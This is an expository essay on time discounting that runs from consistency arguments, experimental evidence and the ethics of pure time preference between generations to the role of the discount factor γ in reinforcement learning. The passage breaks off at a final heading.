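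Koopmans's axioms for the same formula include stationarity, which means roughly that if two programmes of consumption have the same first period, dropping that period and moving everything else one period earlier does not change which programme is better. This resembles the earlier example of €1,000 and €1,100, where adding five years to both dates made no difference. But stationarity concerns rankings made on a single day, so it leads to consistent behaviour only if the agent still uses the same ranking the next day.

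Inconsistent plans can leave an agent with no reward at all. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives an example in which an agent can stop at any step and collect a reward, which is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. The agent considers only the current step and the next one, and counts both equally. At the first step it decides to wait for the 2/3. At the second it sees that it could get 3/4 at the third, so it waits again, and it keeps waiting forever. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 stops at the third step and takes the 3/4.

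Lattimore and Hutter add that such disasters seem rare in practice, even though many game-playing programs search to a fixed depth. They also prove that a small inconsistency, such as a rounding error in γ, causes only a small loss. An agent that foresees its own changes of mind can plan around them by treating its later selves as other players in a game. But *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) shows that when the discount factor varies with time, finding even the first move of such a plan can take time exponential in the size of the problem. The time needed grows much more slowly with a constant factor, which is a good practical reason to prefer a constant γ.

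The Green Book's schedule can produce the same kind of reversal. Suppose a project can deliver either £100 million in sixty years or £103.2 million in sixty-one. The government today applies a rate of 3% between those two years, so it prefers to wait. Forty years later the benefits are twenty and twenty-one years away, where the rate is 3.5%, and a government using the same schedule prefers the earlier benefit. In *Being serious about non-commitment*, the later decision-maker may likewise be whoever is then in office, and will abandon the first government's plan unless that government has bound its successors to it.

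### What people do in experiments

Many people seem to reverse their preferences. Gan and colleagues cite a 1994 experiment by Green, Fristoe and Myerson in which participants preferred $20 now to $50 in three weeks, but $50 in three years and three weeks to $20 in three years. People also pay to restrict their own choices. Strotz described savers who put money into Christmas accounts so that they could not spend it in the summer. An exponential discounter would have no reason to do this.

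The wider evidence is less clear. Cohen and colleagues report a well-established finding that people demand a lower annual return for a long wait than for a short one, as hyperbolic discounting predicts. Hyperbolic discounting also predicts that people choosing between a smaller, earlier payment and a larger, later one will become more patient when both are postponed by the same amount. Most studies find only a weak effect of this kind with money, though the effect is much stronger with food or unpleasant work.

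One possible explanation is that people respond more to the length of an interval than to how far away it is. When researchers divide a long wait into parts and ask about each separately, people demand a higher total return than when asked about the whole wait. The yearly rate then looks lower for longer waits, even if people discount distant years no differently from near ones.

Dated payments are also a poor measure of when people want to consume. Cohen and colleagues describe an experiment in which some participants chose an immediate cheque over a larger sum in two weeks. More than half of them took over two weeks to cash it. Cohen and colleagues also report that in almost all the studies they review, measured time preferences explain less than 5% of the differences in real-world decisions about saving, health and similar matters.

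Some reversals may even be sensible. Dasgupta and Maskin consider a blackbird choosing between two bushes without knowing when the berries on each will ripen. Suppose raspberries worth 100 are expected to ripen in ten hours and blackberries worth 145 in twenty. Each crop also has a two-percentage-point chance of ripening in each hour before its expected time, and crows eat the fruit at a hazard rate of 5% an hour. At the start, the raspberries are worth 64 and the blackberries 69, so the bird should watch the blackberries.

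If neither crop has ripened just before the tenth hour, the raspberries are worth 100 and the blackberries 94, and the bird should switch. Much of the blackberries' appeal was the chance that they would ripen early, and half of the time in which that could happen has now passed. The bird changes its mind because it has learned that neither crop ripened early, so it is not inconsistent in the sense that worried Strotz. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that natural selection may have given animals and people urges that suit situations like this but mislead them when the dates are certain.

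### What consistency leaves open

Consistency is a reason to discount at a constant rate, but it doesn't determine what that rate should be. In the choice between 100 at step 30 and 110 at step 31, an agent with γ = 0.5 always prefers the 100, and an agent with γ = 1, which doesn't discount at all, always prefers the 110. Both keep to their plans, so defending a positive rate requires a separate argument.

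To plan consistently, the agent must also keep the same discount rate as it gets older. Gan and colleagues give an example of an agent that discounts exponentially at each moment but is still inconsistent. It can have 100 at step 3 or 110 at step 4. It begins with γ = 0.95 and plans to wait, because 110 × 0.95 is 104.5. One step later its discount factor has dropped to 0.75, so the 110 is worth only 82.5 and the agent now prefers the 100.

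Consistency does not require an exponential curve either. Constant exponential discounting is the only consistent rule if weights depend only on delay, a condition Gan and colleagues omit when they cite Strotz for this result. Lattimore and Hutter drop this restriction and describe every consistent rule. An agent may assign any weights to calendar dates, as long as the ratios between them stay the same over time. It may later double or halve all the remaining weights, since this doesn't change how it ranks the remaining plans. For example, an agent is consistent if it gives full weight to every reward before a fixed date and none afterwards.

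A price index provides another example. Suppose, as before, that prices rise by 2% in the first year and 8% in the second, and that an investor can have €100 after one year or €105 after two. In today's prices the payments are worth about €98 and €95, so the earlier one is better. After a year the investor compares €100 with 105/1.08, or about €97, and still prefers the €100. The weights, 1, 0.980 and 0.908, are not exponential, but the investor has no reason to change the plan unless the inflation forecast changes.

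Discounting for growth with a separate forecast for each year is consistent for the same reason. Discounting for an unknown hazard is also consistent if the agent updates its beliefs correctly. When the blackbird's berries have survived for ten hours, the bird should divide the weights of all later hours by the chance of surviving that long, which leaves their ratios unchanged. Sozou's hyperbola therefore doesn't lead to reversals when one event would destroy both rewards, unless the agent ignores what it has learned and restarts the curve at every step.

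Dasgupta and Maskin argue that Sozou's model predicts the opposite of the usual preference reversal. As a reward comes closer without disappearing, the hazard looks lower, so the agent should become more willing to wait for a later one. This can happen when the rewards face separate dangers that occur at the same unknown rate, because the survival of both is stronger evidence of a low hazard than the survival of one.

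The Treasury could make its schedule consistent too, by writing dates into it, with 3.5% until 2056 and 3% from then until 2101. A benefit thirty years away would then get a different weight in 2056 than it gets now. That is reasonable if the Treasury is discounting for returns or growth and has grounds to expect either to be lower after 2056. But if it were discounting only because people dislike waiting, it would be hard to explain why a thirty-year wait should matter less in 2056 than it does today.

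## Whether later utility should itself count for less

Suppose again that a dinner tonight and a dinner in ten years are both certain to take place and will bring the same enjoyment. Inflation, interest, growth and risk then give no reason to prefer tonight's. Someone who still counts the later enjoyment for less has a pure time preference, the δ in the Ramsey rule. With Nordhaus's δ of 1.5%, the later dinner counts 86% as much as tonight's.

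People can give later utility less weight in their own lives or in other people's. If someone spends their savings at forty and is poor at eighty, the same person enjoys the spending and suffers the poverty. But a government that discounts the enjoyment of people born in 2150 makes them worse off to benefit somebody else.

People who are more impatient in their own lives don't seem to be more impatient about public policy. Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency, and special obligations*, describes a survey by Jacobs and Matthews in which people who were more impatient about their own affairs discounted less when they judged public policy. Another study found no correlation between people's private impatience and their support for four policies with long-term benefits. So even if a government could measure perfectly how its citizens discount their own later lives, it would not know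 from this how they want it to treat later generations.

### The case for equal weight

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued for a δ of zero in *The Methods of Ethics* (Sidgwick, 1907). He held that the time at which a person exists cannot affect the value of their happiness "from a universal point of view". A utilitarian must therefore care about posterity as much as about the living, except insofar as effects on posterity are less certain, which is the argument from risk.

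Frank Ramsey and the economist Arthur Pigou thought that pure time preference was a failure of imagination. Pigou wrote that people who discount their own future have a defective "telescopic faculty". Ramsey called the practice "ethically indefensible", although economists now include δ in the rule named after him. Experiments give this view some support. In work by Kassam and colleagues, cited by Lloyd, people imagined a future pleasure or pain as less intense than the same experience in the present. Someone who does this underestimates how much the later pain will hurt, which is no reason to give the actual pain less weight.

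Nordhaus suggested that Stern's near-zero δ came from the British utilitarian tradition. But Mogensen (2019), in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, points out that philosophers hostile to utilitarianism hold the same view. John Rawls, probably the most prominent twentieth-century critic of utilitarianism, saw no reason to discount future wellbeing out of pure time preference. Simon Caney, who also rejects utilitarianism, argues that being born later doesn't make anyone less deserving or their needs less pressing.

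Cowen and Parfit calculated that if we discount lives at 1% a year, one life now outweighs a million lives about 1,390 years from now. At 10%, the same is true after 145 years.

| Discount rate on lives | Years until one life now outweighs 1,000 | … 1 million | … 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (economists' median δ) | 1,385 | 2,770 | 4,155 |
| 1% | 694 | 1,388 | 2,083 |
| 1.5% (Nordhaus's δ) | 464 | 928 | 1,392 |
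| 5% | 142 | 283 | 425 |
| 10% | 72 | 145 | 217 |

Parfit also claimed that at a 5% discount rate, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 400 years. The factor is actually about 300 million, and it takes about 425 years to reach a billion. His point still holds, since hardly anyone would let 300 million people die to save one.

An economist might object that 5% and 10% are rates on money, which nobody should apply to lives. At the economists' median δ of 0.5%, one life now counts for only 1.6 lives a century from now. But any constant rate above zero eventually makes one life now count for more than a billion later ones. Even Lloyd, who defends pure time preference, thinks no delay could justify that ranking, although he notes that some writers disagree.

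### What most people want

One defence of discounting is that if most voters care less about the distant future, it would be authoritarian for their government to care more. Parfit replied that this confuses two questions, whether we may care less about later people and whether a government should overrule citizens who believe that we may. A commitment to democracy answers the second question but not the first. If a majority wanted to fight an aggressive war and cared nothing for the foreigners it would kill, that wouldn't show that the foreigners' deaths didn't matter.

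Economists can take δ from what people want in a more technical way, which Kelleher thinks philosophers have misunderstood. Under certain assumptions, any efficient outcome in a market economy maximises a discounted sum of utilities. (He refers readers to his 2025 book for the full derivation.) The formula looks just like the one economists use to rank outcomes morally, but here "efficient" only means that nobody could get more of what they want without somebody else getting less. Economists can use such a model to work out a tax on pollution without claiming that later wellbeing matters less.

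An efficient outcome may still be unfair to later people. Kelleher explains that economists who calculate pollution taxes usually assume that people alive today have the right to pollute. They then measure the cost of pollution by what future people would pay to have less of it. If future people held the right to a clean atmosphere, we would have to pay them, and the efficient outcome would be different. The model can't determine who should hold the right.

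It is also unclear what most people want. A survey that Shane Frederick published in 2003 gave different results depending on the question:

- When he asked people to compare a death from pollution next year with one in a hundred years, 64% called them equally bad.
- When he asked how many lives a programme would have to save in a hundred years to be as good as saving 100 this year, the median answer was 324. This corresponds to a discount rate of about 1.2% a year.
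- One programme would save 55 lives now and 105 in twenty-five years, and another would save 100 now and 50 later. The second saves ten fewer people in total, but 54% preferred it. Anyone who counts only lives and years must discount by at least 0.8% a year to agree with them.

Opponents of discounting often cite the first result. Lloyd argues that, on balance, the survey favours discounting, because people can think two deaths equally bad and still believe they have a stronger duty to prevent the earlier one. He also mentions Frederick's own doubts. Asking people to trade present lives against future ones may itself suggest to them that future lives should count for less, and participants may have doubted a programme would save anyone in a hundred years. If they did, part of the 1.2% is an allowance for risk.

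### Special ties to the next generations

Mogensen defends δ while accepting that everyone has the same moral status. He cares more about his wife than about anybody else, but he doesn't think that other people matter less in general or that strangers ought to share his priorities. Philosophers call his reason for favouring her agent-relative, because it depends on who is acting. Sidgwick's argument is compatible with such reasons. He described the value of happiness from a universal point of view, and he thought it no less reasonable for an individual to take their own happiness as the ultimate end.

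We usually think that parents may favour their children and, to a lesser degree, their grandchildren. If this priority keeps shrinking with each generation, the result resembles a discount for time. Parfit made two objections to this idea. He thought the discount should level off, because it is hard to see why effects on the fifteenth generation should concern us more than effects on the sixteenth. He also thought it shouldn't apply to grave harms. For example, if the US government predicted that atmospheric nuclear tests would kill several people, it would not be entitled to move the tests to the Indian Ocean so that the victims would be foreigners.

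Mogensen argues that special ties can matter even when the harms are grave. If a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, many people think you may divert it onto a side track where it will kill one, but your reasons against diverting it would be much stronger if that one were your own child. This seems right, but it doesn't fully answer Parfit, because someone will die whatever the person at the switch does, whereas the government could cancel its tests.

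Mogensen's other reply is that our largest policies change who will be born. A few centuries after a change in climate policy, perhaps nobody alive would have existed under the old policy. On some accounts, keeping the old policy therefore doesn't harm the people who later live with its results, because they would not otherwise have existed. Mogensen concludes only that it is difficult to give special weight to harm, as distinct from suffering, in decisions like these, not that these people's suffering is unimportant.

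He accepts Parfit's other point, that the discount must level off. Concern for relatives comes on top of the concern we owe to everyone, and only the extra part shrinks. Suppose a woman counts her child's utility ten times as much as a stranger's, and this extra concern halves with each generation. Her child then has a weight of 10, her grandchild 5.5, her great-grandchild 3.25 and the generation after that about 2.1. The weights level off at 1, the weight of a stranger. If generations are thirty years apart, her discount rate is about 2% a year between her child and her grandchild, but less than 0.7% between the fifth generation and the sixth, and practically zero between the fifteenth and the sixteenth.

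A constant rate, by contrast, would eventually make her own descendants count for less than strangers. At 1.5% a year, the utility of people living 500 years from now has a weight of 1/1,710. To defend this by kinship, we would have to prefer a benefit to one of us over the same benefit to 1,710 strangers alive today, which Mogensen considers excessive clan loyalty. He suggests that the weight should never fall below 1/500.

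Because the discount rate declines, earlier and later generations may disagree about the same plan. Mogensen thinks this is acceptable because successive generations consist of different people with different children, and two people can disagree without either being inconsistent. He may be right that nobody has made a mistake in reasoning, but a practical problem remains because each generation has a reason to stop the next from undoing its plans.

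Kinship gives us a reason to favour our nearer descendants over our more distant ones, but not to favour one stranger over another. A Dutch taxpayer with no relatives in Bangladesh might have to choose between paying for clean water there now and paying for emission cuts that will protect people there in a century. The taxpayer is equally unrelated to both groups, so the discount rate should be zero. Mogensen admits that one of the most important choices in climate policy is of this kind.

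To get round it, he considers what humanity might have reason to do as a group. In his example, Hiroko's son and Nadezhda's daughter are drowning, along with a third person whom neither parent knows. The parents can save two people, but only by working together. Hiroko has no reason of her own to prefer Nadezhda's daughter to the third person, and Nadezhda has none to prefer Hiroko's son. Yet it seems they should together save their two children. In the same way, everyone now alive might together have reason to favour the next generation, because its members will all be somebody's children and so none will be a stranger to humanity as a whole.

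The analogy is ingenious, but the world's population has no obvious way to agree on a plan, as two parents on a riverbank can. Mogensen leaves open whether such a group can have reasons at all, and whether its members would be bound by them. He also concedes that the limit of 1/500 still applies. How steeply we may discount our descendants shouldn't depend on whether we happen to have discovered people living on another planet.

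Even if this argument works, it mostly just permits the present generation to discount later utility. Parents may buy their child an expensive present when the money could have helped children in extreme poverty, but most people don't think parents have to. Mogensen believes we are required to be somewhat partial to closer relatives, though much less than we are allowed to be. A government that chose a δ below the maximum kinship permits would therefore usually be doing nothing wrong.

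Lloyd tries to justify pure time preference without relying on kinship. He imagines a person trapped in a bunker who can disarm only one of two missiles. One will kill the 5,000 inhabitants of a town in five days, and the other will kill the 6,000 inhabitants of another town in seventy years. Many people he has asked would save the 5,000. A very small discount rate supports that choice, since any δ above about 0.26% a year makes the nearer town count for more.

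His explanation is that people share a moral burden when they can still influence the same events. The person in the bunker and the inhabitants of the first town can both affect almost everything that happens from next week on, while the inhabitants of the second town will be unable to affect the seventy years before. This also lets him answer Parfit, who observed that nobody proposes caring about people some percentage less for each yard of distance. People who live at the same future date share this burden with us to the same degree, wherever they live.

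This seems a weak basis for letting a thousand more people die. Friends and relatives have usually done something for one another, or at least know that the other exists, whereas the person in the bunker and a stranger in the first town have only a week in common. The explanation also applies only to people capable of moral choice. It gives no reason to put a baby alive this week ahead of a baby born in seventy years, so it can't justify a discount on everyone's utility. Lloyd says only that his argument moves the burden of proof to those who think nearness in time is morally irrelevant.

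Lloyd also thinks the weight must level off above zero, because we have some duty to save people however far away in time they live. So neither he nor Mogensen defends the exponential curve, which falls towards zero.

### How much the present would have to give up

If later people count equally and there are enough of them, even a small benefit to each could outweigh a very large sacrifice today. The economist Kenneth Arrow, whom Mogensen quotes, concluded in 1996 that without pure time preference the present generation should save at least two thirds of its income. He called this an "incredible and unacceptable strain".

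We can derive the figure from the Ramsey rule, using a model in which investments always earn the same return r, however much people save. On the best plan, the discount rate on consumption equals this return, so r = δ + ηg. Consumption should therefore grow at (r − δ)/η a year. To keep consumption growing at a rate g, the society must save a share g/r of its income, which gives

saving rate = (r − δ) / (ηr)

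If δ is zero, the share of income saved is 1/η, which is two thirds when η is 1.5. With a return of 5%, people at the start would live on a third of their income, and their consumption would grow by 3.3% a year. It would take about 33 years to reach the level they could have had from the beginning by saving nothing.

A positive δ lowers the required saving rate, to 47% if δ is 1.5%. A higher η also lowers it. If η is 3 and δ is zero, people should save only a third of their income. An impartial economist can therefore justify less saving without favouring anyone for living earlier, because a higher η gives more weight to gains for poorer people, and in this model the present generation is poorer than all later ones.

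The result also depends on the constant return. In the earlier textbook model, where returns diminish, people who don't discount utility save a third of their income. That is half of Arrow's figure, but still far more than most countries save.

Parfit's reply to the argument doesn't depend on any of these numbers. He thought that if we believe no generation has to make more than a certain sacrifice for its successors, we should say so directly. A discount rate instead makes later utility count for less, which gives the wrong answer when the sacrifice is the same either way. Suppose that we can prevent either 1,000 deaths in fifty years or 100,000 deaths in three hundred, with the same sacrifice on our part. At a δ of 2%, the later deaths count for about as much as 700 of the earlier ones, so discounting implies that we should let the 100,000 die, even though this doesn't reduce any generation's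 sacrifice.

A limit on sacrifice is harder to use than a discount rate. An economist can put δ into a model and calculate the best policy, but a limit requires someone to decide how much sacrifice is too much, and whether the limit applies to each policy separately or to all of them together. But choosing δ doesn't avoid that decision. If we pick 1.5% because it makes the saving rate bearable, we have decided how much sacrifice is bearable without saying so, and the same rate also affects choices where sacrifice isn't at issue.

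Mogensen recognises that kinship can't limit the sacrifice either. If a distant generation's weight never falls below 1/500, a large enough population will still dominate the calculation.

### An endless future

Economists have another argument, which applies only if there is no last generation. In 1960 Tjalling Koopmans showed that rankings of endless streams of utility which meet some plausible conditions must favour earlier utility in at least some comparisons, although none of his conditions mentions impatience. In 1965 Peter Diamond showed that no ranking can meet all of the following conditions:

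- Equal treatment: if two generations exchange their levels of utility, the new stream is exactly as good as the old one.
- The Pareto condition: if one generation is better off and none is worse off, the stream is better.
- Continuity: if every stream in a sequence is exactly as good as some stream X, and the sequence comes closer and closer to a stream Y, then Y is also exactly as good as X.

To see the conflict, suppose that the first generation has a utility of 1 and all the others have 0. By equal treatment, it would be just as good if the second generation had the 1 instead, or the third, or the millionth. As the 1 moves further away, the stream approaches one in which everybody has 0, in the sense that any given generation has 0 once the 1 has moved past it. By continuity, that stream of zeros is as good as the original. But by the Pareto condition it is worse, because the first generation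 is worse off and nobody is better off.

A critic could object that this notion of closeness is already rather like discounting, because it treats a benefit postponed further and further into the future as though it disappeared. But Diamond's result also holds under a stricter notion, in which two streams are close only if every generation has nearly the same utility in both.

If every fraction from 0 to 1 is the utility of some generation in a stream, the Pareto condition implies that raising the generation at 0 to 1 improves the stream. The original stream can also be rearranged. Among eleven generations with utilities of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, the one at 0 gets the 1, and each of the others moves down by 0.1. By equal treatment, the rearranged stream is as good as the original, yet no generation's utility differs by more than 0.1 from its utility in the improved stream. With 101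 generations and steps of 0.01, the difference is at most 0.01, and smaller steps make it as small as we like. Continuity then implies that the improved stream is no better than the original, which contradicts the Pareto condition.

Discounting resolves the conflict by giving up equal treatment. A discounted sum ranks all these streams, rises whenever one generation gains and no other loses, and changes only slightly when utilities change slightly. But one could instead keep equal treatment and give up something else.

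One way is to compare running totals. Under a rule that Carl Christian von Weizsäcker proposed in 1965, one stream is better than another if its total is ahead from some date onwards. The stream with a single 1 then ranks above the stream of zeros however late the 1 comes, so the rule isn't continuous. It also leaves some pairs unranked, such as 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, ... and 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, ..., because the lead keeps changing for ever.

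Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that some rankings compare every pair of utility streams and still satisfy equal treatment and the Pareto condition. His proof doesn't construct one, and William Zame and Luc Lauwers later showed that nobody can write down an explicit rule for such a ranking. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra showed in 2003 that no numerical score, even a discontinuous one, can represent such a ranking. An economist who wants a single number to maximise must therefore give up equal treatment or the Pareto condition. Ranking streams by their long-run average utility gives up the Pareto condition, because a gain to one generation doesn't change an average over infinitely many.

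These results are awkward for anyone who wants to treat all generations alike. But they show only that three attractive conditions conflict, and continuity is the least obviously moral of the three. They also don't support any particular rate, since a γ of 0.5 and a γ of 0.999999 both resolve the conflict. Non-exponential weights with a finite sum, such as 1/(1 + t)², resolve it too.

Humanity may not last forever. If the chance of extinction is 0.1% each year, as Stern assumes, an otherwise endless stream of one unit of utility per year has an expected total of about 1,000 units, even though every generation that exists counts equally.

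### Discounting one's own later life

Many philosophers who reject pure time preference between generations also reject it within a single life. Sidgwick thought that a prudent person should have equal concern for all parts of their life. David Brink defended the same view in 2011, arguing that people are compensated for the sacrifices they make for their own later benefit. If I give up an evening out now for a better holiday next year, I get the holiday, whereas nothing makes up for the loss when somebody else gives something up for my benefit.

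Meghan Sullivan argues in *Time Biases* (2018) that favouring the near future is irrational because it makes a person's life go worse for an arbitrary reason. Someone who puts off an unpleasant hour at the dentist, knowing that it will mean three equally unpleasant hours next year, has chosen two extra hours of discomfort. Next year they will probably wish they had gone earlier, and their only justification will be that the pain was far away when they chose to delay.

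Brink's argument depends on the later person being me in the way that matters. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit pointed out that the psychological links between a person now and the same person much later, such as memories, intentions and character, weaken over time. He thought it could be rational to care less about a later self with whom one has fewer of these links. This might justify a forty-year-old in caring somewhat less about being eighty, but it can't justify caring less about next Tuesday.

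This might not do much to justify the forty-year-old's debts, because if the person at eighty is in some ways like somebody else, leaving them to pay begins to look like leaving a stranger to pay. Parfit drew this conclusion himself, and suggested that great imprudence might be morally wrong even if it isn't irrational.

Weakening links also don't lead to a constant discount rate. Arif Ahmed argued in 2018 that the usual version of this defence supports only a kind of discounting that other people can exploit. That version bases some of our concern for our future on direct links, which weaken over time, and some on the unbroken chain of overlapping links to every later stage of our lives, which doesn't weaken. The weight on later utility therefore levels off, as it did with kinship.

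Suppose half of a man's concern for his future enjoyment is permanent and the other half shrinks by 10% with each year of delay. He can have 100 units of enjoyment in ten years or 104 in eleven. Today the two are worth 67.4 and 68.3 to him, so he would give up a little to switch from the 100 to the 104. After ten years they are worth 100 and 98.8, so he would give up a little more to switch back. If he were offered both exchanges, he would end up with the 100 he started with, minus what he had given up to switch.

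Ahmed takes this as a reason to reject the usual version of the defence. Craig Callender, by contrast, concludes in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting* that people who don't discount exponentially are often rational. He sets out what he considers the best case for the exponential rule as a standard of rationality and finds it badly flawed. For example, someone who knows he will be tempted to switch back can turn down the first exchange.

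## The discount factor in reinforcement learning

The designer of an artificial agent chooses both the reward and the discount factor γ. It can be right to base γ on an economic rate if the reward is money that somebody can invest. Most rewards in reinforcement learning can't be invested, and designers discount them because it makes learning easier.

### When γ can stand for an interest rate

Suppose a program sets the prices at a car park. Its reward each day is the takings, which go into the owner's bank account and earn 5% a year. The program's model includes the car park but not the account, so only γ can reflect the interest on early takings. A factor of 1/1.05 per year, converted to daily steps, makes the program value takings as the owner should.

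A trading program that keeps its profits in its own fund is different. Suppose the fund earns 5% a step, the program's reward is the increase in the fund's value, and the program can make a profit of either 100 in the first step or 108 in the second. If it takes the 100, the fund earns another 5 in the second step and ends up 105 larger, so the 108 is better. Undiscounted rewards also add up to 105 and 108, so they rank the options correctly. With γ = 1/1.05, the first option is worth 100 + 5/1.05 = 104.8 and the second 108/1.05 = 102.9, so the program takes the 100 and ends up with the smaller fund. Discounting here counts the 5% return twice, once in the extra reward of 5 and again in γ.

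The same mistake can make an agent indifferent to growth. Suppose a program decides when to fell trees, which grow by 5% a step, and its reward is the amount of timber it harvests. One tonne left standing for 50 steps becomes 11.5 tonnes, but with γ = 1/1.05 the later harvest counts for 11.5/1.05⁵⁰ = 1, the same as felling the tonne today. With any lower γ, the program fells everything immediately.

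The owner would be right to be indifferent between harvesting now and later if they wanted only money, timber prices stayed the same and the proceeds could earn 5% elsewhere. If the proceeds could earn only 2%, γ should be 1/1.02, and the later harvest would be worth 4.3 times as much as the present one. If the owner needed the timber to build houses, there would be no outside return to count. The trees' growth is already part of the environment, so it can't also justify γ.

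### Converting the rate to the length of a step

Even when the reward is a suitable form of money, γ has to match the length of a time step. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* compares this to the difference between monthly and annual interest rates. The table converts γ = 0.99 to a yearly rate and shows the γ needed to match an ordinary rate of 3% a year.

| Length of one step | Yearly discount rate if γ = 0.99 | γ for a rate of 3% a year |
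|---|---|---|
| A year | 1.01% | 0.971 |
| A month | 12.8% | 0.9975 |
| A week | 69% | 0.9994 |
| A day | about 3,800% | 0.99992 |
| An hour | about 10⁴⁰% | 0.999997 |
| A second | a number with over 137,000 digits | 1 − 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Even Argentina's 40.3% inflation in 2016 would justify a daily discount factor of only 0.9991. Robots and game-playing programs often act several times a second, which would put the factor per action even closer to 1, so inflation and interest can't explain the discount factors they usually use.

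A designer who wanted a particular economic discount rate would also have to change γ whenever the length of the time step changed. If a robot goes from 10 decisions a second to 100 and γ stays at 0.99, its effective horizon falls from ten seconds to one. Keeping the same discount rate per second would require a γ of about 0.999. Even raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 makes a constant, endless reward worth over 10% more, according to the same paper.

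### What discounting does for the learning method

Dewanto and Gallagher call discounting inherent if γ describes something about the task, such as the owner's interest rate or a constant risk of being shut down, and artificial if the designer adds γ as part of the method for solving the task. Rawat describes a similar difference between disciplines. Economists treat the discount factor as a fact about someone's preferences, whereas in reinforcement learning it is often a setting that the user adjusts.

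According to Dewanto and Gallagher, researchers typically train an agent to maximise a discounted sum of rewards, then judge it by its undiscounted total over the last few trials. This suggests that much of the discounting is artificial, because if γ described how much later rewards mattered, the discounted sum would be the natural score.

Besides keeping endless sums finite, artificial discounting guarantees that a standard way of calculating values will work. Rawat's version of the bus-engine problem is small enough to show how. The engine has either low or high mileage:

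- Keeping a low-mileage engine earns 1, and half the time the engine then moves to high mileage.
- Keeping a high-mileage engine earns 0.2, and the engine stays at high mileage.
- Replacing the engine costs 0.5, and the next period starts at low mileage.

A computer can start by guessing that both states are worth 0. For each action available in a state, it then adds the immediate reward to γ times the guess for the next state, averaging over the possible next states, and replaces the state's guess with the largest result. This is the Bellman update, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, who developed the method in the 1950s. Repeating it with γ = 0.9 leads to the correct values, 5.34 for low mileage and 4.31 for high.

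The guesses must approach the correct values because the update is a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the largest error by at least a factor of γ:

max |V_new − V*| ≤ γ × max |V_old − V*|

Here V* is the correct values, and the maximum is over all states. Each update multiplies the old guesses by γ, and neither averaging over next states nor choosing the best action can increase the largest error. In the engine problem the largest error starts at 5.34, so 60 updates are guaranteed to reduce it below 0.01. With γ = 0.99, the same guarantee takes about 850 updates. With γ = 1 there is no guarantee, and the guesses grow by about 0.5 per update forever.

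Discounting also reduces the variance of the reward totals an agent learns from. If each reward includes independent noise with a variance of 1, the discounted sum has a variance of 1/(1 − γ²), which is about 5 at γ = 0.9, 50 at γ = 0.99 and 500 at γ = 0.999. An agent might compare discounted sums to find out whether an action adds 1 to its immediate reward. To get the standard error of its estimate for that action down to 0.5, it needs about 21 trials at γ = 0.9 and about 2,000 at γ = 0.999.

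Discounting reduces noise but also introduces bias, because it shrinks some distant rewards that really are consequences of the action. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives 100 steps later adds only 0.00003 to the sum, so the agent will practically never learn to pursue it. The designer has to balance this bias against the noise.

Dewanto and Gallagher illustrate the trade-off with Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action in each state, on a task where the agent moves through a grid to a goal. Lower discount factors led to worse policies (rules that give the agent's action in each state), while higher ones slowed learning. The policy that was best in the long run became optimal under discounting at a γ of about 0.83, and values around that level combined good results with fast learning. But this threshold varies from task to task and is difficult to calculate, even with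 exact knowledge of how the environment works.

A γ below the threshold can still be a sensible choice. In 2008, Marek Petrik and Bruno Scherrer showed that when most steps bring no reward, lowering γ can reduce the errors in an agent's value estimates by more than it distorts the objective. The agent may then perform better even though its objective is slightly wrong.

### Average reward and Blackwell optimality

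An agent can also handle endless rewards without any discount factor, by maximising its average reward per step over the long run. Ronald Howard studied this objective in 1960. For a given policy it is

g = lim (1/T) × (expected total reward over T steps), as T grows without limit

In the engine problem, an operator who replaces every high-mileage engine has a low-mileage engine two thirds of the time, so they earn an average of ⅔ × 1 − ⅓ × 0.5 = 0.5 per period. An operator who never replaces the engine eventually earns 0.2 per period.

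To compare states, the agent subtracts the average reward from each period's reward and adds up the results. With an average of 0.5, a low-mileage engine is worth exactly 1 more than a high-mileage one. The differences between states stay finite even though the total reward doesn't, so subtracting the average lets the agent compare states, as discounting does in the ordinary calculation.

A reward received only once does not change the long-run average reward per step. Suppose that two routes lead to a job that pays 1 per step for ever. The first step on one route pays a bonus of 10, and the first step on the other pays nothing. Both routes have an average reward of 1, and would even if the bonus were a million, so an agent that maximises average reward has no reason to prefer the route with the bonus.

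David Blackwell proposed a stricter standard in 1962. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it maximises the discounted sum for every γ from some critical value up to, but not including, 1. With the bonus, the discounted sum is 10 + γ/(1 − γ), and without it the sum is γ/(1 − γ). We can rewrite these as

- with the bonus: 1/(1 − γ) + 9
- without the bonus: 1/(1 − γ) − 1

The first term is the average reward divided by 1 − γ, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1. If two policies have different averages, the one with the higher average is therefore better when γ is close enough to 1. Here the averages are equal, so the ranking depends on the second term, which is 10 higher for the route with the bonus.

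Further terms can break closer ties. Dewanto and Gallagher give an example of two policies that each earn 2 in total, with no reward after the second step. One earns 2 immediately, and the other earns 1 in each of the first two steps, so their discounted sums are 2 and 1 + γ. The first sum is larger for every γ below 1, so only the first policy is Blackwell optimal. Blackwell optimality therefore favors earlier reward only to break ties, never when doing so would lower the long-run average reward.

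In the engine problem, the critical discount factor is 14/23, or about 0.61. Above it, the best discounted policy is to replace high-mileage engines, which also gives the highest average reward. Below it, the replacement cost of 0.5 outweighs the discounted later profits, so the best discounted policy never replaces the old engine.

Dewanto and Gallagher recommend maximising average reward directly in tasks where the agent keeps returning to the same states. They acknowledge that without discounting, the simple Bellman update may not converge, although subtracting a reference value at each update can fix this. The theory is also harder if the agent can enter one of several regions that it can never leave, because the average reward then depends on which region it enters.

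One proposal is to treat tasks that end, such as games, as one endless task that restarts after each round. In experiments on two tasks, learning by average reward reached the same performance as learning by total reward, but faster. This need not happen in every task. If one strategy earns 10 points in 10 steps and another earns 6 points in 5 steps, the second has the higher average per step, but the first is better for anyone who cares about the score of each game because it earns more per round.

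### Whether discounting can define the goal of an endless task

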